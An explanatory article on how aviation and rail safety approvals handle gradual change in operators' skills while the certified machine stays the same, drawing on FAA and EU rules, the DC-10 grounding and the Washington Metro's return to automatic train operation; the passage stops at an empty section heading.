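# How safety certification handles drift when the machine stays the same and its operators do not

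## What does a safety certificate vouch for, and what can drift after it is issued?

In safety certification, a public authority examines a machine, a company or a person and formally finds that it meets a stated safety standard. Aircraft, trains and, increasingly, automated cars go through it. The applicant gathers evidence from tests, calculations and inspections. The authority checks the evidence against the standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, also called an approval.

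The evidence behind a safety certificate dates from a particular time, and some of it concerns people. Few automated systems do a whole job alone. A pilot takes over when the autopilot disconnects, and a driver takes the wheel when a car's automation reaches its limits. An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or takes over from a machine, such as a pilot, train driver, car driver or remote supervisor. An authority that approves the machine has to form some view of how well its operators will perform. An aircraft model can stay in service for decades, and the machine may stay the same while its operators retire, lose practice or train to a different syllabus. Drift is any gradual change, after approval, in something the approval's safety claim depends on.

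### Four approvals behind one flight

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* section lists nine kinds of certificate that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, may issue. Four of them matter most for an airliner on a scheduled route in the United States.

The type certificate approves an aircraft's design, and one certificate covers every aircraft of the model. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA issues it when it finds that the aircraft's design, manufacture and performance are sound and that the aircraft meets the minimum standards. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the online federal rules (eCFR), requires the manufacturer to submit the design with the test reports and computations that show compliance. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The FAA settles which rules the aircraft must meet in the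 second phase, flight tests take place in the fifth, and the FAA issues the type certificate in the sixth. The seventh ends with a separate approval for production.

An airworthiness certificate covers one particular aircraft. The FAA issues it after finding that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, on inspection, is in condition for safe operation. Two aircraft can share a type certificate, but a cracked wing spar on one concerns only that aircraft.

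The airline needs its own certificate. Under the U.S. Code, the FAA must find that the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely, and the certificate lists the places and airways the airline may serve. Finally, each pilot holds an individual certificate. The Code also requires the FAA to find that the pilot is qualified for the position and physically able to do it, and the FAA may set terms for how long the certificate lasts, periodic examinations and tests of physical fitness.

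These approvals allow for different kinds of change over time. Congress plainly expected pilots to change, hence the periodic examinations. The design approval allows for ageing only in the machine. In the eCFR, the "type design" consists of drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials, manufacturing processes and airworthiness limitations, which include the inspections and part replacements that a structure needs as it wears. It does not cover the people who will fly the aircraft. A nearby rule also separates faults in the machine from the way people use it. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they have happened, unless they determine that improper maintenance or use was the cause.

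The FAA has divided its offices in a similar way. An older report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes one FAA service that approves designs and individual aircraft and a different service that oversees pilots and airlines. This makes sense because testing a wing and examining a pilot call for different expertise, but it means a design approval can depend on an assumption about pilots while the evidence about actual pilots collects in another office.

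### The safety case and the certification assumption

In several industries, particularly in Europe, regulators expect the reasoning behind an approval to be set out as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) links the spread of the method to disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Regulators had previously asked companies to satisfy a prescriptive code, but afterwards they increasingly asked companies to make the argument for safety themselves.

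Kelly describes a safety case as requirements, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. He reports that people tend to neglect the argument, leaving readers with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and little explanation of how it bears on the safety objectives. In his example of an industrial press, the top claim is that the control system's logic is free of faults. Two lines of reasoning support it, that the logic meets every safety requirement and that it excludes every software hazard the analysts identified. Kelly supports the second with a narrower claim, that the press can close unintentionally past its point of no return only if a component fails. The argument can stop there because fault analysis and directed tests support that claim directly.

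Kelly also insists that nobody can argue for safety without a context, since even a house brick is dangerous in the wrong use. A safety case must therefore state the conditions it covers, including the expected lifetime of the system and of the argument. If that lifetime is thirty years, the argument presumably has to hold for whoever is operating the system in year thirty. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS procedure, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), partly addresses this. Before equipment enters service, the project must confirm that arrangements such as training courses are in place to maintain the predicted level of safety for as long as the equipment is in use. However, operators can still lose their skills after completing a course.

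A certification assumption is something the approval takes as true without testing it in each case. A typical one is that a pilot who hears a given warning will recognise the problem and start the right response within a few seconds. A manufacturer can test this with a sample of pilots in a simulator, but not with every pilot who will ever fly the aircraft, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

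The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that automated systems rest on assumptions about aircraft, pilots and operating conditions, and that designers struggle to anticipate the variety of real operations. It adds that traditional methods for assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. Congress had already addressed part of this problem in December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA may delegate some certification work to qualified private persons, but under the amended U.S. Code it must review and validate the underlying assumptions about human factors before delegating findings on a critical feature of a large airliner, except for routine tasks. This check takes place at the time of approval, and the subsection sets no date for repeating it.

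### What stays fixed in a frozen machine

A frozen system is one whose software does not change in service unless the authority approves, or the maker releases, a new version. Its competence is fixed in the sense that, given the same input and internal state, it produces the same output in its twentieth year as in its first. Some learned models draw random numbers as they run, and for those the same input gives the same spread of outputs. Software doesn't get tired or lose skills through lack of practice, and every copy of a version is alike.

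The machine as a whole is less constant than its software. Sensors wear, get dirty and lose calibration, so the same scene produces a different input. A software update may behave differently from the frozen version in cases nobody thought to compare. The surroundings also change, with new road markings, busier airspace and vehicles that did not exist when the maker collected its test data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that engineers write down such dependencies as a contract for each learned component. The contract would list the assumptions under which the component should work, such as those about sensor quality, environmental conditions, delays and the operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds for which an automated system is approved). If an assumption fails, the component should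 report its status as unknown or degraded instead of passing on a doubtful output. Their examples don't include assumptions about the person who takes over, though the method doesn't seem to rule them out.

### How operators vary

Human competence varies in at least three ways that matter to an approval. It differs between people, so two pilots may pass the same examination on the same day, one comfortably and the other barely. One person's competence also changes within a day through fatigue, and over months or years through practice or the lack of it. The FAA notes that how often a pilot performs a task affects proficiency in it, and that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to do the work when the automation is unavailable. The loss of a learned skill through lack of practice is called skill fade.

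The third kind of variation is in the workforce. Experienced people retire, companies recruit from different backgrounds, and training courses get shorter or move into simulators. Average skill can shift even if no individual gets worse. Pilots who learned on older aircraft bring manual experience to automated ones, while their successors may have flown with automation almost from the start. Pilots in both groups can hold valid certificates. Evidence is needed to tell whether the newer group is worse at taking over from the automation, and it could well be better at supervising the automation.

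Working practice can drift as well, even among highly skilled people. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, modelled work as movement within boundaries. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and together these pressures tend to push everyday behaviour towards the limit of safe performance. Where a system has several layers of defence, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody is warned to stop. Rasmussen interpreted the Zeebrugge ferry disaster as drift of this kind, produced by separate departments each trying to be efficient. Snook, in *Friendly Fire*, coined the term "practical drift" for the slow separation of practice from written procedure, and used it to explain how two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. Both accounts come largely from looking back at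 accidents, so it is hard to know how often the same drift ends harmlessly. A later simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the movement Rasmussen described, but because the model is built on his description, it is better evidence that the idea is coherent than that real organisations behave this way.

The design assumptions behind a certificate usually refer to the procedure in the manual. If crews have settled into a different routine, those assumptions may be false even though the crews are as capable as ever.

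### A simple formula

Suppose a machine hands over control unexpectedly λ times per hour of operation, and the operator recovers the situation with probability r. A fraction 1 − r of the handovers then ends in an accident, so

accident rate per hour = λ(1 − r).

If a machine hands over control once in every 100,000 hours and its operators recover 99 times in 100, there is one accident per 10 million hours. If the operators' recovery rate slips to 95%, the accident rate rises to one per 2 million hours with no change in the machine. An examiner might see 99% and 95% as similar marks, but the accident rate depends on how often operators fail, which has risen fivefold, from 1% to 5% of handovers.

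The change would be hard to see from outside. The machine's fault log would look the same, since λ hasn't changed. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would go from an average of one such accident in ten years to one in two years, and several years could pass before anyone was confident that the rate had changed. The average can fall to 0.95 without the whole workforce declining, for example if nine operators in ten stay at 0.99 and the tenth falls to 0.59.

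The formula is crude because it counts every failed recovery as an accident and doesn't distinguish easy handovers from hard ones. It also makes r look like a property of the operator alone, although a clear warning or a few extra seconds can raise it for everybody. λ and r may also be linked. If a software update halves the number of handovers, but operators who meet them less often fail three times as frequently, the accident rate rises by half. Still, the formula separates two ways an approved system can become less safe. Worn sensors and changed surroundings mostly affect λ, while lost practice, new recruits and altered routines affect r, which the design approval typically takes as given.

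### When there is no operator to take over

The formula applies only where somebody can take over. The FAA sorts the automation of each task into one of four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot do the task. Supervised automation does it while the pilot watches, ready to step in. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it is running, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task when it doesn't. With autonomous automation the pilot has no means of doing the task, so r drops out of the formula, at least for that task.

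An approval may still depend on people if the authority uses them as the standard for judging the machine. The FAA lists as an open problem how to define requirements for work that humans have traditionally done, such as seeing and avoiding other aircraft. For a driverless car, the standard might be a competent human driver. If human drivers slowly got worse over twenty years, an unchanged car that crashed as often as before would look better by comparison, and it might pass a test it would once have failed. The same car would look worse if drivers improved.

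The driver of a partly automated car must take over from it when needed, and that driver's crash record may also help set the safety standard for the next car. If drivers lose practice, the first car could have more accidents and the next could be held to a lower standard.

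## How long does an aircraft's approval last, and what ends it?

A type certificate has no expiry date in either the United States or the European Union. Under section 21.51 of the US federal aviation regulations, it stays in effect until the holder surrenders it, the FAA suspends or revokes it, or the FAA sets a termination date. The US rules do set time limits elsewhere. A provisional type certificate, which permits limited flying before full approval, lasts 24 months in one class and 12 in the other under section 21.77. An application for an airliner's type certificate lapses after five years under section 21.17, unless the FAA has agreed to a longer period. The lack of an expiry date on the type certificate itself therefore looks deliberate.

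The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues type certificates for the EU, and point 21.A.51 of the EU rules gives them an unlimited duration too. Britain kept the wording when it left the EU. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *21.A.51 Duration and continued validity*, a certificate stays valid only while its holder complies with the design rules and nobody surrenders or revokes it. A European approval therefore depends on a working company that can, for instance, collect reports of failures.

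When EU-wide certification replaced national systems in September 2003, manufacturers did not have to prove again that most existing designs were safe. Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (2012) treats most designs with an earlier national certificate as approved under the new system. EASA could still object if it determined that the old standards or the service record did not provide equivalent safety.

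A reasonable argument for this is that drawings don't wear out, and repeating a wing-strength calculation after ten years would give the same answer unless someone had learned more about wings. Authorities focus instead on individual aircraft, which do wear out, and on events that reveal something new about a design.

### The certificate for one aircraft

A standard airworthiness certificate can also last indefinitely. The eCFR's *§ 21.181 Duration* keeps it in effect as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and its maintenance and alterations follow parts 43 and 91 of the federal rules. If an airline skips required maintenance, the certificate presumably stops being effective without anybody revoking it. Some experimental certificates expire, such as those for research flying, which last at most three years before renewal.

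US airline rules also require FAA inspections and records reviews for older airliners. Under section 121.1105, the first is due no later than five years after the start of an aircraft's 15th year in service, and others must follow at least every seven years.

The EU reviews its aircraft far more often. The UK CAA's *AMC M.A.901 Aircraft airworthiness review*, guidance that Britain took over from the EU, describes a periodic review of the aircraft and its records, which leads to an airworthiness review certificate valid for one year. The rule itself, the UK CAA's *M.A.901 Aircraft airworthiness review*, lets the company that manages an airliner's maintenance extend this certificate up to twice, by a year each time, if the aircraft has remained in a "controlled environment". Roughly, this means that one approved organisation has managed the aircraft for the past 12 months and approved workshops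 have maintained it. Such an airliner can therefore go three years between full reviews. EASA allows an extension even while an aircraft is in long-term storage, if it still meets these conditions.

In a full review, an approved reviewer first checks the records. Flying hours and flight counts must be up to date, maintenance must have been done on time, parts with a fixed life must be within it, and the aircraft must still match its approved design. The reviewer then inspects the aircraft for unresolved defects and mismatches with the records. The only item that involves pilots is the flight manual, which must be the right one for the aircraft.

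The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/100* (2026) changes the review process from 7 August 2026. Before the amendment, a reviewer could in some cases only recommend a certificate, which the national authority then issued. The amendment is meant to limit this to cases where the authority's involvement is necessary for safety. Its recitals still describe a periodic review and mention no new interval.

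### Reports from service

An approved design comes back into question when something goes wrong in service. Section 21.3 in the eCFR requires US manufacturers to report thirteen kinds of occurrence within 24 hours. These include fires, engine failures, brake failures, flight-control faults that impair the aircraft's handling, and the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument. The list does not include a crew misreading an instrument that is working properly.

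EU law is broader. Regulation 376/2014 gives people and companies 72 hours to report, and the Commission's 2015 list of reportable occurrences includes a crew's dangerous misinterpretation of an automation mode. A rise in such reports could show that pilots were coming to understand a system less well, although no set number of reports would require EASA to reconsider the design.

US rules set numerical limits for one approval, known as ETOPS, which a twin-engined airliner needs to fly routes far from any airport where it could land on one engine. Under section 21.4, manufacturers must report monthly, or quarterly if the FAA agrees, on how often engines shut down in flight across the world fleet. They must also issue whatever service information airlines need to keep the 12-month average at or below a limit. For aircraft approved to fly up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport, the limit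 starts at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours and drops to 0.02, or one per 50,000 hours, once airlines have completed the required corrections. The limit is 0.02 for approvals of up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that.

Some manufacturers obtain ETOPS approval before the aircraft has built up a service record. They must run a system for tracking and solving problems over the fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours. For twin-engine aircraft, the tracking continues until the engine shutdown rate is within the limit and the FAA judges it stable. Few other parts of aircraft certification tie an approval so closely to continuing evidence.

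### Airworthiness directives

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive under part 39 of the federal rules when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft and thinks the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive is a binding order to inspect, repair, modify or restrict the aircraft, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. If the fix requires a design change, section 21.99 obliges the manufacturer to submit one on request and, after approval, to make the details available to everyone flying the type. EU directives work in much the same way, and each must identify the unsafe condition, the affected aircraft, the required action, the time allowed and the date of entry into force.

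Directives are routine. ARSA's *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026), a monthly list from the US trade association for repair stations, records four on 8 May 2026 alone. Their requirements included measuring fuselage panel thickness on some Airbus aircraft and installing new wiring for the tail controls of some Gulfstream jets. The type certificates stayed in force, but the owners had more to do before they could legally fly.

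Sometimes the remedy is an instruction to the pilots. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026) requires a revision of the flight manual, following a report that two main electrical supplies on a Falcon 2000EX business jet had failed together after flap extension on approach. Such a revision can leave a fault in place and rely on crews to avoid or cope with it, so the approval then rests on more assumptions about crews.

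### Changed products and grandfathering

Manufacturers often stretch an old model, re-engine it or give it a new flight deck. The changed product rule, in sections 21.19 and 21.101, determines which safety standards the altered aircraft must meet. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would need a substantially complete investigation of compliance, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft has to meet current standards. Otherwise, by default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of application.

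An older standard is still enough if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the area in question is unaffected, or if meeting the new standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. The older standard can't be earlier than the one already in the type certificate. As a result, a newly built aircraft may contain systems that meet rules from decades before, which is informally called "grandfathering." The Boeing 737 MAX, whose grounding a later section describes, entered service in 2017 on an amended version of a type certificate from 1967.

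A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft does not keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used to certify it no longer hold. The *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) of the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, a group of outside experts set up by the FAA, lists examples that include pressurising an unpressurised cabin, reducing the minimum crew and converting a piloted aircraft to autonomous operation.

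The danger in grandfathering is that small changes can add up to large differences from the original product. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says this had happened, and gives it as the reason for the modern version of the rule, which dates from 2000. The FAA must now consider each change together with the relevant earlier ones, but it evaluates the change and its effects and does not certify the whole aircraft again.

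After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress required another review. Aviation authorities from several countries proposed a "reference type design", a fixed version of the aircraft against which the FAA would measure all later changes combined. The committee generally did not favour the idea, but it offered a compromise definition in case the FAA went ahead. Its concern was partly commercial. Big changes often take longer than the application period allows, and if the standards changed in the meantime, manufacturers might drop improvements that would have made aircraft safer. The worry seems fair, but a manufacturer that has avoided a new certificate for fifty years also has an obvious interest in raising it.

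Reform has been slow. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA aimed to update the rule by the end of 2025. In June 2026, the eCFR still showed no amendment to section 21.101 on this point, and the committee did not deliver its addendum until July.

The FAA can also override grandfathering for a whole class of aircraft. In 2001, after a fuel-tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the agency issued a special regulation called SFAR 88. It covered turbine-powered airliners type-certified after 1 January 1958 that had at least 30 seats or a payload of at least 7,500 pounds. The certificate holders had 18 months to review their fuel tank systems against specified standards, develop any design changes needed and write maintenance instructions to keep ignition sources out. An authority could presumably order a similar review of old assumptions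 about pilots.

### Retirement through the limit of validity

A fuselage stretches slightly each time it is pressurised and relaxes when the pressure drops, and over many flights this can start cracks. In 1988 a large section of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had made almost 90,000 flights, killing a flight attendant. Small cracks at neighbouring rivets had joined up, an example of what engineers call widespread fatigue damage. Inspection is a poor defence, since cracks individually too small to find can together weaken the structure below its required strength.

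Section 25.571 of the US rules requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for the engineering data that supports the structural maintenance programme. The limit is given in flight cycles (one cycle is a take-off and landing), flight hours or both. Up to this limit, the manufacturer has shown, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. If the FAA issues the type certificate before the testing ends, no aircraft may fly more than half the number of cycles that the test structure has completed.

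Suppose the limit for a model is 60,000 cycles or 120,000 hours, whichever comes first. An aircraft that makes six 90-minute flights a day reaches 60,000 cycles in about 27 years, after 90,000 hours. One that makes two eight-hour flights a day reaches 120,000 hours in about 20 years, after 15,000 cycles.

Once an aircraft reaches its limit of validity, section 121.1115 forbids US airlines to operate it. The type certificate is unaffected, so younger aircraft of the same model can keep flying. Section 26.23 allows an extension if someone provides evidence for a higher limit, though the extension may require extra inspections or modifications. A 2010 rule applied the system to existing types above 75,000 pounds, and the EU adopted its own version in 2020. Many airliners become uneconomic and are retired before they reach the limit.

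### Does automation software have a limit?

Neither the US nor the EU rules set a limit of validity for software as such, and the nearest equivalent is an occasional directive. In 2015 the FAA issued one for the Boeing 787 because a counter in the software of its generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft could then lose all its alternating-current electricity. The directive required airlines to switch the power off at intervals. Each restart reset the counter, so repeated restarts did not bring the software closer to retirement.

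This is sensible for the code, which doesn't wear out with use. But the limit of validity applies to evidence, and the approval of an autopilot also rests on evidence that can become dated, such as simulator trials with the pilots of a particular decade. Setting a limit for that evidence would be harder, because flight cycles are a good measure of what causes fatigue in metal and nobody has an equivalent measure of change in a workforce of pilots. A limit in calendar years would be simple, though arbitrary. EASA's proposed rules for artificial intelligence, which a later section covers, put more weight on monitoring in service.

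### The suspension of the DC-10

The FAA's strongest action is to withdraw the approval. Under the U.S. Code, it may reinspect an aircraft or investigate at any time, and may suspend or revoke a certificate if it decides that safety and the public interest require this.

On 25 May 1979, the left engine of an American Airlines DC-10 and the pylon that held it to the wing tore away during take-off from Chicago. The crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. Inspectors then found cracked pylons on other DC-10s, and on 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which grounded the US fleet. The FAA also barred foreign DC-10s from American airspace.

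The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, traced the crack to maintenance. The manufacturer's procedure was to remove the engine first and then the pylon. To save time, American and Continental had been taking both off together with a forklift, and a slight misalignment could crack the pylon's rear mounting. Continental had found and repaired two such cracks in the months before the accident. Because the damage looked like a maintenance error, neither the airline nor the manufacturer thought the rules required a report to the FAA. The NTSB also criticised the design as vulnerable to such damage. The crew had slowed to the climb speed their engine-failure procedure prescribed, which was too slow for a wing that had lost part of its lift.

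The FAA lifted the suspension of the DC-10's approval on 13 July, after 37 days, once it was satisfied that the pylon met the standard if airlines maintained and inspected it properly. The type design had not changed between certification and the accident, but the way mechanics handled the aircraft had. Their shortcut, which led to the suspension, is a good example of the drift that Rasmussen described.

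### Which triggers could a change in pilots set off?

The airworthiness review, the limit of validity and the manufacturer's reporting duty in section 21.3 would work the same way whether an aircraft model's pilots were excellent or badly out of practice.

The changed product rule looks more promising, because it treats a change as significant if the assumptions used for certification no longer hold. Current FAA guidance, as quoted by the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee, lists "Pilot training, if necessary" among its examples of what those assumptions cover. But the rule applies only when somebody applies to change the aircraft, so the FAA has nothing to assess if training declines while the design stays the same. The committee's proposed definition would also drop the training example. It derives the assumptions from the product's key characteristics, which include the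 minimum crew and the human-machine interface but not training.

In the EU, the type certificate does cover some training. Its definition in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, includes the minimum syllabus for a pilot's type rating (the qualification to fly a particular model), so a manufacturer that wants a shorter syllabus has to get a change approved. But the syllabus would stay the same even if pilots forgot half of it within two years. The periodic checks on pilots, covered in a later section, ought to detect that.

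The engine shutdown limits for long-range twin-engine aircraft are the only numerical trigger that crews could set off directly. The reported rate covers all shutdowns except those planned for flight training, and the FAA's definition includes shutdowns that the crew initiates. If pilots began to misread warnings and shut down healthy engines, the fleet average would rise and the manufacturer would have to respond. A slow or clumsy reaction to a real engine failure would not show up in the rate.

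Part 39 allows the FAA to issue a directive only for an unsafe condition in the product, but the FAA might reasonably find one in a display or control that crews keep misusing. To issue a directive over gradual skill fade, it would have to notice that crews were struggling and then decide that the aircraft was at fault, not the training.

The test for suspending a certificate is the loosest, since the U.S. Code refers to safety and the public interest without specifying whose conduct created the danger. The DC-10 case suggests that a change in people's behaviour can be enough to justify suspension, at least when it leaves cracks that an inspector can see. The same part of the Code gives the FAA a more direct remedy for pilots, because it may re-examine any of them at any time. If several thousand pilots were short of practice but their aircraft had not changed, the FAA would probably tighten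 their training and leave the type certificate alone.

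## How long does a railway's approval last, and what ends it?

Under European rail law, a train's authorisation has no end date, but the company that runs it must renew its own approval at least every five years.

### The single safety certificate

Directive (EU) 2016/798 (European Union, 2020) requires a company to hold a single safety certificate before it runs trains on the European Union's main network. To get one, the company must show that it has a safety management system (the audited procedures by which it finds and controls safety risks) and that it can operate safely where it plans to run. If its trains will run in more than one member state, the European Union Agency for Railways issues the certificate. A company that stays in one country may apply to the national safety authority instead.

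*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/763* (2018) sets the normal validity of an approval at five years. The issuing body may grant a shorter period if that is needed to control risks, and it must record its reasons.

At renewal, the company resubmits its documents and describes what it has changed since the last certificate. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Application guide for the granting of single safety certificates* (2025) recommends a targeted reassessment of those changes and of what inspectors have found since then. Assessors can reopen the whole file if the company explains its changes poorly or if inspections raised serious concerns. Renewal therefore mostly examines deliberate changes, and a gradual loss of skill among drivers would come up only if an inspector had noticed it.

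The certificate does cover people in one respect, because the directive requires a safety management system to include staff training and a way to make sure staff stay competent. That goes further than an aircraft's type certificate, but the assessor examines the company's procedure and doesn't test the drivers. Drivers hold their own licences, which a later section covers.

The organisations that run the track and signals need a similar five-year approval, called a safety authorisation. They must have it revised early if they substantially change the infrastructure, the signalling or how they operate them.

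### Supervision between renewals

National safety authorities check that companies use the procedures they described. Each company sends its authority a yearly report on its safety targets, internal audits and malfunctions. If an inspector finds a serious safety risk, the authority can restrict or suspend the trains at once. If the restriction or suspension lasts more than three months and the EU agency issued the certificate, the authority must ask the agency to restrict or revoke the certificate.

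Companies must also report major changes in the categories of staff they employ and the types of vehicle they use. A company that replaced half its experienced drivers with new recruits would still employ the same categories of staff, so it would probably have nothing to report under this rule.

### Authorisation of the train

A different law, Directive (EU) 2016/797, covers the vehicles. The EU agency or a national authority authorises a vehicle to enter the market for a stated area of use. It can also authorise a vehicle type, so that later vehicles built to the same design need less checking. The directive sets no expiry date for an individual vehicle's authorisation. If the technical rules change, a type's authorisation may need renewal before manufacturers build more of that type, but vehicles already in service keep their authorisations.

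An owner who modifies a vehicle needs a new authorisation if the work takes a basic design characteristic outside the range that the EU's technical specifications allow, if it could reduce the vehicle's overall safety, or if the specifications require a new authorisation for that kind of work. Using the vehicle in a new area also requires one. If a vehicle in service turns out not to meet the essential safety requirements, the authorities can restrict its use and ultimately revoke its authorisation.

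All of these conditions concern the vehicle or the place where it runs. The authorisation would remain valid even if drivers went from braking by hand at every station to doing so once a month.

### When is a change "significant"?

Railway companies change many things that don't affect a vehicle's authorisation, such as timetables, staffing and working methods. The EU's common safety method for risk assessment, in Regulation (EU) No 402/2013, applies to these changes. It covers technical and operational changes, and organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance.

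The "proposer", usually the company making the change, first asks whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, and considers six criteria:

- the worst credible result if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- how new the change is, to the industry or to the company
- how complex it is
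- whether the company can monitor the change afterwards and step in
- whether the company can go back to the old arrangement
- how the change adds up with other recent ones that the company judged not significant

For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. It can do this by following an established code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then reviews the work. For any other change that affects safety, the company only has to document its decision. The company therefore largely decides for itself whether an outsider checks its reasoning.

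A company must update its safety certificate when it makes a "substantial" change, which is different from a "significant" one. The agency's guide gives examples. A freight company that starts to carry dangerous goods has made a substantial change that is probably also significant. Running trains more often is not a substantial change, though it may be a significant one. An internal reorganisation could be significant, and a large enough one may also require an updated certificate.

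### Does a change in drivers count?

The method is unlikely to apply to skill fade, because if drivers slowly get worse at stopping a train by hand, nobody has proposed a change for the company to assess.

A company that orders its drivers to use automatic operation on every possible trip has clearly made an operational change, but it is harder to say whether the change is significant. Poor manual braking might send a train past a platform or a red signal, but in many cases the automatic protection system would stop the train, and the first criterion takes that barrier into account. The change is not complex, and on most networks it is not new. The best argument for calling it significant is that its effects are slow to reverse, because the company can withdraw the order in a day but drivers who have lost the skill will need longer to get it back. The change is also hard to monitor, since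 drivers who rarely brake by hand produce little data on how well they do it.

A reasonable company could still decide that the change was not significant. It would then have to manage the risk through its own procedures, which Directive 2016/798 requires to cover new risks where people and machines work together. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Safety management system requirements for safety certification or safety authorisation* (2022) lists staff competence and the management of change as separate requirements. A company that noticed its drivers getting worse would probably call it a training problem.

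### Keeping a signalling safety case current

Railways must also show that signalling and automatic driving equipment is safe, so engineers write a safety case under the European standards known as EN 5012x. EN 50126 covers the system's life from first concept to decommissioning. EN 50128 covered software until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. Under EN 50129, a safety case for electronic signalling must include a definition of the system, evidence of quality and safety management, and a technical argument that the system stays safe when parts fail.

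There are three levels of safety case. A manufacturer writes one for a product, such as an on-board computer, wherever a railway might use it. Another covers a general kind of application, and a third covers one particular installation. If the manufacturer changes the software, its engineers analyse the effects, repeat the affected tests and revise the product's case. Each railway that installs the new version then has to check whether its own case still holds.

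The standards set no expiry date for a safety case. The railway is supposed to compare the system's performance in service with the assumptions in the case. This works well for electronic parts, because the railway can check the actual failure rate in its maintenance records against the target rate in the case.

Manufacturers usually pass assumptions about people to the railway as "safety-related application conditions". For example, a condition might require the driver to brake by hand if the train misses the signal for a station stop. The railway adds this duty to its rule book and training, but such conditions don't normally specify how often drivers must succeed, so the railway has little to compare its drivers' results with.

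### Positive train control in the United States

Positive train control automatically stops trains to prevent certain collisions and overspeed derailments. Congress made it mandatory on many US main lines in 2008. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) certifies each railway's system on the basis of a safety plan, which serves much the same purpose as a European safety case. The railway must get FRA approval before changing safety-critical elements of the system, and it must report failures. The FRA's approval of a type of system lasts five years, but it extends automatically and indefinitely if a railway obtains certification for a system of that type within that time.

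The US rules go further than the European ones on drivers' skills. If a railway wants to use train control to run trains fully automatically, its safety plan must list the hazards that the driver has to deal with and include training for the return to manual control. To keep up their manual skills, drivers must start and stop trains by hand on some trips, and the railway can also, for example, give them a four-hour period of manual driving or four hours in a full simulator. The plan must set how often they do this. Approval of the system therefore comes with a practice requirement for drivers, although the rule prescribes hours of practice and not a level of performance. These rules don't apply to most city metros, including Washington's.

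### How the Washington Metro lost automatic operation

The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with trains that accelerated and braked automatically while an operator rode in the cab. This automatic train operation depends on a separate protection system that locates trains and limits their speed. On 22 June 2009, near Fort Totten station on the Red Line, the detection equipment failed to detect a stopped train, and the train behind it received commands to travel at 55 mph. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the second train, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (2025). Metro then told its operators to drive by hand.

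Investigators later found that automatic operation was not the cause (Progressive Railroading, *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines*, 2025). Operators driving by hand took their speed limits from the same detection system, so the ban did not fix the fault. It did put a person in charge of the brakes, which probably helped somewhat while engineers dealt with the faulty circuits. But operators then drove by hand for most of the next 15 years, long enough that many had little or no experience of automatic mode.

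The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the independent body that oversees Metro's safety, reports in *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) that an operator tried the automatic mode without permission in March 2023, partly out of curiosity. The train did not pick up the signal that should have stopped it at Innovation Center station. Metro had not yet tested and certified that signal for automatic use. The operator, who had also been eating, reacted too slowly, and the train ran one and a half cars past its mark. The controllers had not noticed the symbol on their screens that showed the train's mode.

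### What Metro had to show about the equipment

Metro's project to restore automatic operation covered infrastructure, training, and safety and operations, according to an inspection report by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2023). Early in the project, an audit by the commission (2021) found that Metro was proceeding without following its own safety certification procedures.

Those procedures required Metro to identify hazards, rate their likelihood and severity, and reduce the risks during design, construction, testing and commissioning. According to the minutes of its December 2024 meeting, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2025) checked that Metro completed the steps it had planned, and Metro could not carry passengers in automatic mode until the commission agreed. The review took nearly five years. On 9 December 2024, the commission approved automatic operation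 for the Red Line and a return to the higher speeds the line was designed for.

Metro's draft plan for the automatic mode kept manual driving for bad weather, rail yards, places where crews were working on the track, and sections where trains in both directions share one track. Operators would therefore drive by hand in some of the hardest conditions with less everyday practice. The minutes contain no condition on how much manual driving operators should keep doing.

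### What Metro had to show about its operators

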